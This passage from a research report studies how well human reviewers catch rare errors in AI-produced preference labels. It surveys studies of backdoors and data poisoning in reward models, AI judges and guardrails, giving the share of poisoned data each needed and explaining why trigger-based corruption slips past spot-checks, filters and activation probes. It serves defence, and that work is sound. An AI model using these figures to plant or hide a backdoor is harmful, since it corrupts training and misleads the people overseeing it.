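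Physicians caught missing information about as often as they caught false statements. This matters for labels because one answer can be worse than another only because it leaves out a warning, and nothing on the screen marks the omission. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that runs automated checks on AI output, collected other results on how often people find omissions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in text, averaging 61.8%. Missing words are easier to find than missing facts because the sentence around a missing word usually looks wrong, while a clinical note that leaves out an allergy can still read well.

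Fox and colleagues found a much larger difference between types of error when language models did the checking. They gave each model a correct clinical note and a flawed copy, and counted how often it scored the flawed copy lower, with ties counting as half. The eight designs did this 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, and guessing would give 50%. A model used as a second reviewer might therefore add little protection against omissions that a person missed.

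Fox and colleagues also describe a study with no planted errors, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. We can't tell from these rates alone whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms.

A wrong suggestion can strongly affect even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

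| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since correct suggestions could have helped people reach 80%. An incorrect rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a radiologist accepted the suggestion, because they could have chosen a different wrong category. Every participant saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that made them more trusting.

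### How people describe checking less

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. One person described examining a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This resembles the complacency that researchers have produced in flight simulators.

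Other people said they chose to check less when the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry, and one said they would not use the AI's output directly for high-value work. Another knew they were checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But some hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking too little. One realized it only after finding that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

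People could also stay busy without checking anything. One person described long exchanges with an AI in which they mostly answered "yes" or "no" or told it to fix whatever hadn't worked. A label reviewer who clicks steadily through a batch might also look busy without checking the labels.

The interviewers asked for occasions when people checked too little, so we can't use the answers to estimate how common those occasions are. People may also remember a lapse mainly when something went wrong, and they can't recall errors they never discovered.

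Dissanayake and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment in which 36 people had an AI agent write code for six short programming tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a hidden defect but passed the tests. The instructions explained that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

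People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The rate was 17% among beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, people rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did some checking beyond the required tests, but it was often the wrong kind. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the AI to check its own work. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect, but they didn't recognize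 what it meant.

Reviewers can fail in the same ways when they check a label. They might look up the date in an answer when the false claim is about a medicine, or find the right page and misread it.

The experiment also tested whether a failure makes people more alert. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after one with an obvious defect, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. One success could be enough to make people relax again. But the 11 cases came from only six people, the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and overall, people did about equally well on hidden defects before (39%) and after (40%) an obvious one. Like the air traffic experiment, these results give little reason to expect one bad label to keep a reviewer alert for long.

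### The conditions nobody has tested

The experiments used such different material that an average catch rate would mean little, but their designs can be compared.

| Study | Share of items with an error | Length | Type of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the last 7 (57%) | 10 tables, about 9 minutes | Wrong digit; value from the wrong cell; broken rule | 82%; about 77%; 31% |
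| Schroeder and colleagues | Unknown | Usually 20 excerpts, about 35 minutes | No planted errors | Not measured |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%) | 18 drafts | False or missing information in replies to patients | 25–35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 (24%) | 50 mammograms | Wrong category | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 programming tasks | Hidden defect in code | 39% |

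None of the studies compared here tested error rates below 1%. The lowest known error rate is 22%, more than 20 times that of a 99% accurate labeler. No participant reviewed more than 50 items, far fewer than a batch of 1,000 labels or a full day's work. None of the studies planted errors in preference labels. Epping and colleagues studied rarity in labeling, but their participants had no AI label to accept.

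Reviewers may do especially badly when errors are rare and the rules are difficult. If rarity raised the criterion c by 1 on the scale used earlier, with no loss of discriminability, the catch rate would fall from 82% to about 47% for wrong digits in the emissions tables, and from 31% to about 7% for broken rules. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how far the criterion would move in this task. But it suggests that the catch rates in the table are more likely to be too high than too low for a similar task with rare errors.

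Researchers could test much of this without asking anyone to work all day. If 400 people each reviewed 100 preference labels, 99 of them correct and one a planted error, the researchers could estimate the average catch rate to within about five percentage points. At 30 seconds a label, each person would work for 50 minutes and the study would take about 330 hours of reviewing. Sessions of several hours would take proportionately more reviewing time, and at an error rate of 0.1%, each person would need to review about 1,000 labels to encounter one error.

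## Why is corruption that depends on a trigger especially hard to catch?

A tampered labeler can pick the worse answer nearly every time its trigger appears and still be about 99% accurate overall, because very few items contain the trigger. Suppose a labeler compares 100,000 pairs of answers to cooking questions, and 100 of the questions mention marmalade. It makes 1,000 ordinary errors on the other questions and, because someone tampered with it, gets all 100 marmalade questions wrong. Its accuracy is 98.9%, compared with about 99.0% without the tampering.

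If t is the share of items that contain the trigger, then

overall accuracy = (1 − t) × accuracy on ordinary items + t × accuracy on triggered items.

Even if accuracy on triggered items drops to zero, overall accuracy can't fall by more than t, which is a tenth of a percentage point here.

A company that estimates accuracy from a sample is unlikely to notice a drop from 99% to 98.9%. In a random sample of 2,000 labels, a perfect checker would find about 20 errors if nobody had tampered with the labeler and about 22 if someone had. Chance alone typically moves that count by four or five in either direction. To detect the drop reliably, the company would have to check tens of thousands of labels and know the error rate from before the tampering.

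Security researchers call hidden behavior that depends on a trigger a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" It normally gives the right city even if the user suggests a wrong one, but when a particular phrase comes before the question, it agrees with the user. It does this on nearly all prompts with the phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts is about 88%, the same as before it had the backdoor. The model's ordinary behavior doesn't reveal the phrase, so "to find it by testing, you would have to guess it."

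A label reviewer can come across the trigger without guessing it, because marmalade questions will turn up in the batch by chance. But the reviewer then has to notice that these questions have something in common.

### A mistake or a matter of taste?

A reviewer who notices a bad marmalade label will probably correct it like any other mistake. That is enough to fix an ordinary error, at least for that item, but here it leaves 99 other corrupted labels in the data, and the labeler will get the next marmalade question wrong too. Catching a corrupted label is useful mainly if it leads someone to find the others.

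Many corrupted labels won't look like mistakes, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each pair. Any two of the three chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more often about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

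These pairs were probably harder than most, because the researchers had kept only the best two reports for each question. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, people's agreement approached 80% on a random sample of 300 pairs.

People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people judged some pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their original preference had been slight, they did so in only 17 of 29 (59%).

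Complete agreement is even rarer when people have more options or when more people judge each item. Three annotators choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of items in *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five judges all agreed on about 25% of items.

Experts disagree with each other often enough that a reviewer's own preference is weak evidence that a label is corrupt. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with correct labels about 29% of the time, as often as Lv and colleagues' experts disagreed with each other. If tampering reverses a label, the reviewer disagrees with it about 71% of the time, which is only about 2.5 times as often. If 0.1% of labels are corrupted, the reviewer's disagreement raises the probability that a label is corrupt to only about 0.25%.

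A reviewer who objected whenever they preferred the other answer would object to about 580 of 2,000 such pairs. To keep objections manageable, they have to let differences of taste pass, and they will let some corrupted labels pass for the same reason.

Differences in taste usually harm a model less than corrupted labels do. If some people prefer short recipes and others long ones, their choices partly cancel out in training, while a tampered labeler's choices don't. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite, because an AI labeler applies even a bad principle consistently. The AI labelers in the *TaP* study agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

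Software that screens data also has trouble catching bad examples that look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 5,040 ordinary math examples mixed with 100 that the researchers had written to make a model leak private data. Most versions of the filters found none of the 100, and the best one missed more than half. The planted examples were on topic and contained nothing harmful or badly written. The results show that bad examples can be hard to spot from their content even when they make up about one in fifty, though the test didn't use preference labels.

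### How much poisoned data is enough?

Poisoning means putting bad examples into a model's training data. Someone might poison the data that trains an AI labeler, which then produces corrupted labels. Those labels can then poison the reward model or chatbot that learns from them. Published experiments have tested both kinds of poisoning, usually with 0.5% to 10% of the data poisoned.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports an early experiment on preference data. The researchers took a public data set in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers, and altered some of the examples so that a trigger would reverse the preference. Altering 0.5% of the examples, or 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy on triggered items from 75% to 44%, so it scored the more harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary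 items held up even when 10% of the examples were poisoned.

However, poisoning the reward model was easier than poisoning the chatbot that learned from it. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of the data before the chatbot reliably picked up the harmful behavior. A smaller share was enough when they trained the models for longer or limited the attack to one topic.

Later work reports success with similar or smaller shares. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the internals of reward models, cites one study in which 0.5% of preference data was enough to plant a backdoor in a chatbot, and another in which reversing 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

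*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models after training them on preference data in which 3% or 5% of the pairs had been altered. One test measured how much more often each model mentioned a chosen subject, such as a company or a politician, when a trigger was present. The average increase ranged from less than one percentage point for the most resistant model to 82 points for the most vulnerable, and larger models weren't consistently safer. Without the trigger, nearly all the models stayed within about 2 percentage points of models trained on clean data. The effect also spread to some triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a search for the exact trigger might miss part of the problem.

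Standard performance tests may not reveal a planted preference even when a large share of the training data is poisoned. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favored answers with a negative view of AI. The models learned this preference, yet their scores on a standard benchmark improved. A human reviewer would be much more likely to notice the preference, because a random sample of 100 pairs would contain about ten with the same slant.

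In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned AI judges, which do much the same job as AI labelers. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. After they poisoned 1% of its training data, it gave the top score to 81% of answers that contained the trigger. They also tested a guardrail, which is a model that decides whether a request is safe, and a judge that chose the better of two answers.

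| Model | Share of training data poisoned | Effect on ordinary items | Effect on triggered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | 0.5% | Accuracy held up | Accuracy fell from 75% to 44% |
| Judge that gives scores (Tong and colleagues) | 1% | Agreement with another AI judge fell by about 5 points | Average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5 |
| Guardrail (Tong and colleagues) | 10% | Accuracy stayed at 92.7% | Share misclassified rose from 45% to 83% |
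| Judge that compares two answers (Tong and colleagues) | 10% | Agreement with another AI judge fell from 79% to 54% | Share of wins for the favored model rose from 23% to 95% |

The last row is the closest to preference labeling, but its tampering would also be the easiest to notice, because a labeler whose ordinary accuracy dropped by 25 points would fail almost any spot-check. An attacker therefore can't assume that a backdoor will leave the rest of the labeler's work intact, although it did in several of these experiments.

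The results for judges also depended on how much control the attacker had over the training data. The table shows cases of full control. With 10% of the data poisoned and the same kind of trigger, the scoring judge gave the top score 94% of the time under full control, 25% under partial control and about 1% under the least control.

Looking inside a poisoned model doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined a reward model trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. On one set of questions, a classifier that read the model's internal activity distinguished triggered pairs from ordinary ones only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 93% after the researchers used another tool to split that activity into simpler features. On a second set of questions, the classifier was right 89% of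 the time even without this step. But the researchers had trained it on pairs they knew contained the trigger, which a company that didn't know the trigger couldn't do.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

How well spot-checks work depends on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. If the attacker needs 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about ten poisoned examples however large the data set is. If 200 examples are always enough, the same sample will contain fewer of them as the data set grows.

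Rando and Tramèr varied the amount of poison in a data set of fixed size, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together. The best evidence that the number matters comes from pretraining, the stage before preference training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 documents were enough for every size, and 100 were not, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

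These were whole documents, averaging well over a thousand words or word fragments, whereas a preference label is a single choice between two answers. We can therefore infer little from the figure of 250 about how many corrupted labels would be enough. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, they also found that the number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data, but those examples were complete responses, not preference labels.

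*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden behavior in AI agents that use software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters, but its threshold was higher. Across 161 training runs of one small model, the backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. There is no universal minimum, and these fine-tuning results don't establish how many preference labels an attacker would need.

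If the effect of corrupted preference labels also depends on their number rather than their share of the data, larger data sets will be harder to protect with a spot-check of fixed size. In a set of one million labels with 250 corrupted ones, a random sample of 2,000 would contain an average of 0.5 corrupted labels, and most such samples would contain none.

### A spot-check of 2,000 labels

In the cooking example, the batch has 100,000 labels, including 1,000 honest errors and 100 corrupted labels. Suppose a person checks 2,000 labels chosen at random, which takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. The sample should contain about 20 honest errors and 2 corrupted labels.

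The number of corrupted labels that the reviewer catches will vary from one sample to the next. Its average, λ, is

λ = n × p × h,

where n is the number of labels checked, p is the prevalence of corrupted labels and h is the hit rate. A perfect reviewer has a λ of 2,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 2. Because corrupted labels are rare, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a good approximation of the chances:

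chance of at least one catch = 1 − e^(−λ)

chance of at least three catches = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

| Hit rate | Average number caught | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of catching at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 86% | 32% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 75% | 17% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 45% | 2% |

The 70% figure comes from the visual search experiment in which people found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence. The 30% figure is close to the share of extremely rare items that players found in Airport Scanner.

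A reviewer with a 70% hit rate will probably catch at least one corrupted label, but it will be hard to pick out from the other labels they object to. They will also catch about 14 honest errors and, if they wrongly object to 2% of the correct labels, raise about 40 false alarms. On average, 1.4 of their roughly 55 objections will concern corruption.

Someone reading those 55 objections might not suspect a pattern even after seeing two marmalade questions. Suppose the questions contain 5,000 other words or topics, each as rare as marmalade and scattered at random. About seven of them would appear in two or more of the 55 objections by coincidence, so two marmalade questions wouldn't stand out. Three would be a much better clue, because the chance that any of the 5,000 would appear three or more times is only about 13%.

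*SAGE* (2026) describes software that finds poisoned images by comparing images with examples that people have already confirmed are poisoned. In tests with three kinds of attack, two to five confirmed examples were enough to find most of the others. Whatever corrupted labels have in common may be harder for software to use than the similarities between poisoned images. The method also requires someone to have recognized the first examples as poisoned, and a reviewer who corrects a marmalade label as an ordinary mistake hasn't done that.

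Splitting the work among several people makes the pattern harder to see. If four reviewers each check a quarter of the sample and together catch three corrupted labels, the chance that the same person catches all three is only one in sixteen. Otherwise, no reviewer sees more than two of the marmalade mistakes. To find the pattern, someone would have to collect the reviewers' objections and look for what they have in common.

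### Better attention or a bigger sample?

In this example, even a reviewer who never misses an error will usually fail to see the pattern, because two-thirds of random samples contain fewer than three corrupted labels. Training, rest and more time per label could at best raise the hit rate from 70% to 100%, which would raise the chance of catching at least three from 17% to 32%. Any further improvement has to come from checking more labels or choosing them differently.

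To have a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted label, the reviewer needs a 5% chance of catching none. That means e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ must be about 3. Since λ is n × p × h, the required sample is

n = 3 / (prevalence × hit rate).

The same method gives the sample needed for at least three catches, for which λ must be about 6.3.

| Hit rate | Labels to check for a 95% chance of one catch | Labels to check for a 95% chance of three catches |
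|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| 70% | 4,300 | 9,000 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 21,000 |

Reviewing 9,000 labels at 30 seconds each would take 75 hours. The reviewer would also raise about 240 other objections, so someone would still have to notice the marmalade questions among them.

The example is a difficult case because only 0.1% of the labels are corrupted. The smallest share that *SAFER* reports as enough to manipulate a model trained on preferences is 0.3%. If 500 of the 100,000 labels (0.5%) were corrupted, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten of them. A reviewer with a 70% hit rate would then have a 97% chance of catching at least three, and one with a 30% hit rate would have a 58% chance. About 7 of the first reviewer's 60 objections would concern corrupted labels, and a person comparing the objections might well notice the pattern. A spot-check can therefore work against an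 attacker who needs to corrupt a fairly large share of the labels.

All these figures apply when the company chooses labels at random from the whole batch. If it checks only the first 2,000 labels and the marmalade questions arrive later, in the orange season, the reviewer will see none of them.

They also assume that catching one corrupted label doesn't affect the chance of catching another. But corrupted labels with the same trigger may be alike, so a reviewer may catch all of them or none. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the reviewer knows enough about marmalade to catch every bad label, and a 30% chance that they know too little to catch any. The average hit rate is still 70%, but the chance of catching at least one in the sample of 2,000 falls from 75% to about 61%. The chance of catching at least three rises from 17% to about 23%, because a reviewer who can recognize one bad marmalade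 recipe can recognize the others.

The hit rates are the least certain part of the calculation because they come from people searching for objects in pictures. Nobody has measured them for rare corrupted preference labels. The true rate could be well below 30% if the trigger appears mostly in pairs where the two answers are close, or near 100% if the labeler recommends something absurd, such as boiling marmalade in its plastic lid.

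### If you knew where to look

Suppose a reviewer is told to check marmalade questions and picks 20 of the 100 at random, all with wrong labels. Even if the reviewer notices only 30% of wrong labels, they will catch six on average and have about a 96% chance of catching at least three. This takes ten minutes. At the same hit rate, checking labels at random from the whole dataset would take about 175 hours to give a similar chance.

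Choosing questions by the feature that triggers the corruption raises the share of wrong labels from about 1% to 100%. An error rate that high is obvious even to a reviewer who is no more attentive than before and still misses most of the errors.

It is hard to know which feature to choose. Sorting the questions by broad topic might not help much. If 5,000 of the 100,000 questions are about preserves, and these include all 100 marmalade questions, only 2% of the labels in that group are corrupted. That is 20 times the share in the whole batch, so a sample of 2,000 preserves questions would contain about 40 corrupted labels, but the reviewer would need a reason to pick preserves rather than soups or pastry.

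Testing every possible word would take far too long. Checking 20 labels for each of 5,000 words could mean reading as many as 100,000 labels, the size of the whole batch, although some labels could count toward several words. A word list might still miss the trigger. Tong and colleagues also used writing styles and sentence structures as triggers, and a reviewer could read dozens of questions in the same style without thinking to check the style.

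## What helps reviewers catch rare errors?

A company can change when reviewers see the AI's label, what they look for, or which labels they review. Psychologists have tested several such changes, mostly on students searching pictures, and a few reduced misses. But a change that helps reviewers catch single wrong labels won't necessarily help anyone notice that all the marmalade labels are wrong.

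### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A hint that is usually right can do a lot of harm when it is wrong. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no hints. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display that had a T, and in half of those that didn't. The circle marked the T 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% of the time for the other, and nobody told either group how accurate it was.

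| Share of Ts that people found | No circles | Circles usually wrong | Circles usually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all displays with a T | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| When the circle marked the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| When the circle marked another letter | – | 62% | 42% |

The reliable circles helped people overall, so removing them would have caused more misses. Showing a hint only after people judge for themselves might keep the benefit and reduce the harm.

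Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with students she had trained to find cancers in mammograms. Each of her two experiments had 20 participants, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. A computer marked suspicious areas with a red box. Of every 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a box on the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

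In one experiment, students missed 29% of the cancers when the box appeared with the image, and 21% when they answered first, then saw the box and answered again. False alarms did not change significantly. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was right, students who had answered first missed more cancers (11%, compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their original answers.

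Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who trusted a misplaced box and answered "present" was marked correct without having seen the cancer. Their second answers took about half a second on average, so few of them can have searched the image again. But false alarms on healthy images with boxes didn't rise, and they should have if trust in the boxes were the whole explanation. Kunar found this combination of results puzzling.

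Du-Crow and colleagues, whose work Kunar discusses, suggested that judging first can make people search less carefully, because they know a computer will help them afterwards. In their eye-tracking data, people who expected help covered less of the image on the first look than people who expected none. Kunar's students still missed fewer cancers overall, so any loss of care in the first search didn't cancel the benefit.

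Making the computer's help optional worked less well. In Kunar's other experiment, students could ask for the box after answering, but did so for only 34% of images, and they weren't significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, although their false-alarm rate was also lower (17% versus 30%). If a company asks reviewers to judge first, it should probably show them the AI's label afterwards every time.

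For preference labels, the reviewer would choose answer A or B, and software would compare that choice with the AI's pick. This might also weaken the low-prevalence effect. Wrong labels are rare, but if A and B are each the better answer about half the time, neither choice is rare, so the reviewer has no reason to get into the habit of giving one answer.

Reviewers working alone will disagree with many correct labels. Suppose the AI picks the better answer 99% of the time, a reviewer does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 pairs, they will disagree on about 108, and the AI will be wrong in only 9 of those. The reviewer's choice therefore shouldn't automatically replace the label. Someone has to look again at the 108 pairs, which include nine of the ten wrong labels, but that is much less work than rereading all 1,000. The experts who compared research reports disagreed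 with each other 29% of the time. If reviewers disagree with correct labels that often, there will be about 294 disagreements, with only 7 wrong labels among them.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators marked what short sentences revealed about the speaker. For example, "My wife is smart" suggests that the speaker is an adult. Annotators saw a model's answers only after making their own initial judgments. The researchers chose this order to keep the model from influencing people, but they didn't compare it with any other, so we can't tell how much it helped.

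The project also shows why the model's answer is still worth seeing. When the researchers compared the original human labels with the final ones, they found that the labels annotators had applied were usually right, but that annotators had applied most labels to only about half of the sentences that needed them. That figure probably exaggerates how much the annotators missed, because the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed, and had also revised the labeling rules.

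Judging first could help reviewers catch individual errors, but it doesn't change which pairs they see. A random sample of 2,000 labels from the cooking batch would still contain only about two corrupted marmalade labels, too few to reveal a pattern.

### Warnings and wording

Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes would be much easier. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments on such warnings, with 40 people in each, using similar mammograms and red boxes. Half the participants read about the benefits of the boxes and half read a warning.

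A mild warning that the boxes could make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly had no effect. In the second experiment, the researchers told people that the boxes were often wrong and added, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD is short for computer-aided detection). When half the images contained a cancer, people who read this warning missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box, though the statistical evidence was weak. In the third experiment, where only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the same warning reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce misses.

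Even people who had read the strong warning were still influenced by the boxes. The comparison group had also read praise for the boxes, so the praise may explain some of the difference. A company whose labeler is 99% accurate can't honestly tell reviewers that it is often wrong, and a milder warning may have no effect. Warnings therefore seem to be a weak way to help reviewers catch rare errors.

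How a computer presents its verdict may matter more. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a written message beside each mammogram. Four groups, 152 students in total, each looked at 300 images, 10% of which contained a cancer. The computer was correct on two-thirds of the images.

| Message on suspicious images | Message on other images |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
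| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only suspicious images did. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest, and the groups did not differ significantly in false alarms. Oddly, students who saw "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed more cancers when the message appeared than when it didn't, which the researchers couldn't explain. The four groups took part in separate experiments, so the ranking needs a direct test.

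An AI labeler gives a verdict on every pair, like the computer in the groups that missed more cancers. A company that uses a second model to look for wrong labels could put a warning on the suspicious ones and leave the rest unmarked, because a green tick might encourage reviewers to skip them. Leaving them unmarked could help reviewers catch single errors that the second model fails to flag, but it wouldn't reveal what those errors have in common.

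### Picking the most suspicious item

Another approach is to ask people which item looks most like the target, instead of whether a target is there. Taylor and colleagues tested this in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, which reports three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. In what the researchers call "similarity search", people picked an item from every display, whether or not it contained a target. People who received the usual instructions missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. The researchers detected no such effect with similarity search in any of the experiments, though with about 40 people in each, they could have missed a small one.

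The drawback of similarity search is that people pick an item every time, even though most displays contain no target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a follow-up in which Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to pick an item and then decide whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second decision. Similarity search may get people to look at the right item, but it doesn't make them more willing to call it a target.

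Companies could adapt the idea by showing reviewers ten labels at a time and asking which is most likely to be wrong. A batch of 1,000 labels would produce 100 picks for a second person to check. If ten of the labels are wrong, nine or ten of the groups will include at least one of them. If reviewers picked a wrong label from each of those groups, nearly 10% of the labels the second person checks would be wrong, instead of 1%.

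This arrangement would help less than it seems to. According to Kunar, people in the visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%. If those rates applied here, an ordinary reviewer checking all 1,000 labels would catch seven of the ten errors. For two people to catch as many, the first would have to pick a wrong label in about 87% of the groups that contained one. The first person would also have to compare ten pairs of answers in each group, which is far harder than comparing a dozen letters. The second person would raise fewer false alarms, though, because they would see only about 90 correct labels instead of 990.

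Nobody appears to have tried this with labels. It could help reviewers detect single errors, but the picks would still be spread over the same range of topics. Marmalade would stand out only if reviewers had seen enough of the corrupted labels.

### Planting errors so that reviewers expect them

If people miss rare errors because they don't expect them, a company can add known errors to the batch they review. Airport baggage scanners similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images. When a screener finds one, the machine immediately reveals that it was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which threat detection rose more at airports that adopted the system than at those that didn't. Other differences between the airports could have contributed, and the data on screeners' performance are classified.

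The probe-trial researchers tested the idea in four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays and showed people the answer after each. For one group, the added displays all contained a T and were scattered through the session. The other group saw them in one block in the middle, and half contained a T. With the added displays, both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and they improved by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

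Planting targets only helped people find targets of the same kind. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding ordinary Ts but not ordinary Os, and the reverse was true when they were all Os. When the researchers planted some of each, people improved more on the letter planted more often.

In the third experiment, which used eye-tracking, 32 people found 76% of the ordinary targets when the session included planted ones, up from 68%. The eye-tracking suggests they improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted more often, which made them less likely to overlook it. They didn't search significantly more of each display before giving up, and they were no better at recognizing a target once they had looked at it.

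In the last experiment, planted targets helped even when people never learned which ones were planted. But without feedback, people got better at finding only the letter that was planted more often. Feedback may help partly because it makes people notice the planted targets they missed.

Planted errors should resemble the errors a company is worried about. Invented quotations would probably prepare reviewers for other invented quotations, but not for mistakes in arithmetic. If a trigger causes the errors, the company has to guess what the corrupted labels look like, but it might not need to guess the topic. Planting a few recipes for jam that won't set could also make reviewers more alert to runny marmalade. Even then, they might correct each bad marmalade label without noticing the pattern.

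Planted errors also take time to review. The eye-tracking experiment had one planted target for every three ordinary displays. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 labels would need about 333 planted errors, which would add nearly three hours of reviewing. If the hit rate rose from 70% to 78%, the reviewer would catch about 0.8 more of the ten real errors. Reviewing another 333 real labels in that time would catch about 2.3. When most labels go unreviewed, reviewing more of them looks like the better choice.

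The result could differ at a prevalence of 1%. Ordinary targets in these experiments were at least ten times as common, and planted errors may help more when people would otherwise almost never see an error. Also, a company that already reviews every label can't use the time to review more.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Unlike these remedies, a second model can make real errors more common among the labels a person sees. If two models label every pair and a person sees only the pairs on which the models disagree, the person reads far fewer labels, and a much larger share of them are wrong.

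Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this method to transcribe entries from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. The system accepted a field, such as a doctor's address, if both models gave the same text; otherwise, a person looked at the page and both versions. A second pair of models and another person independently repeated this process, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

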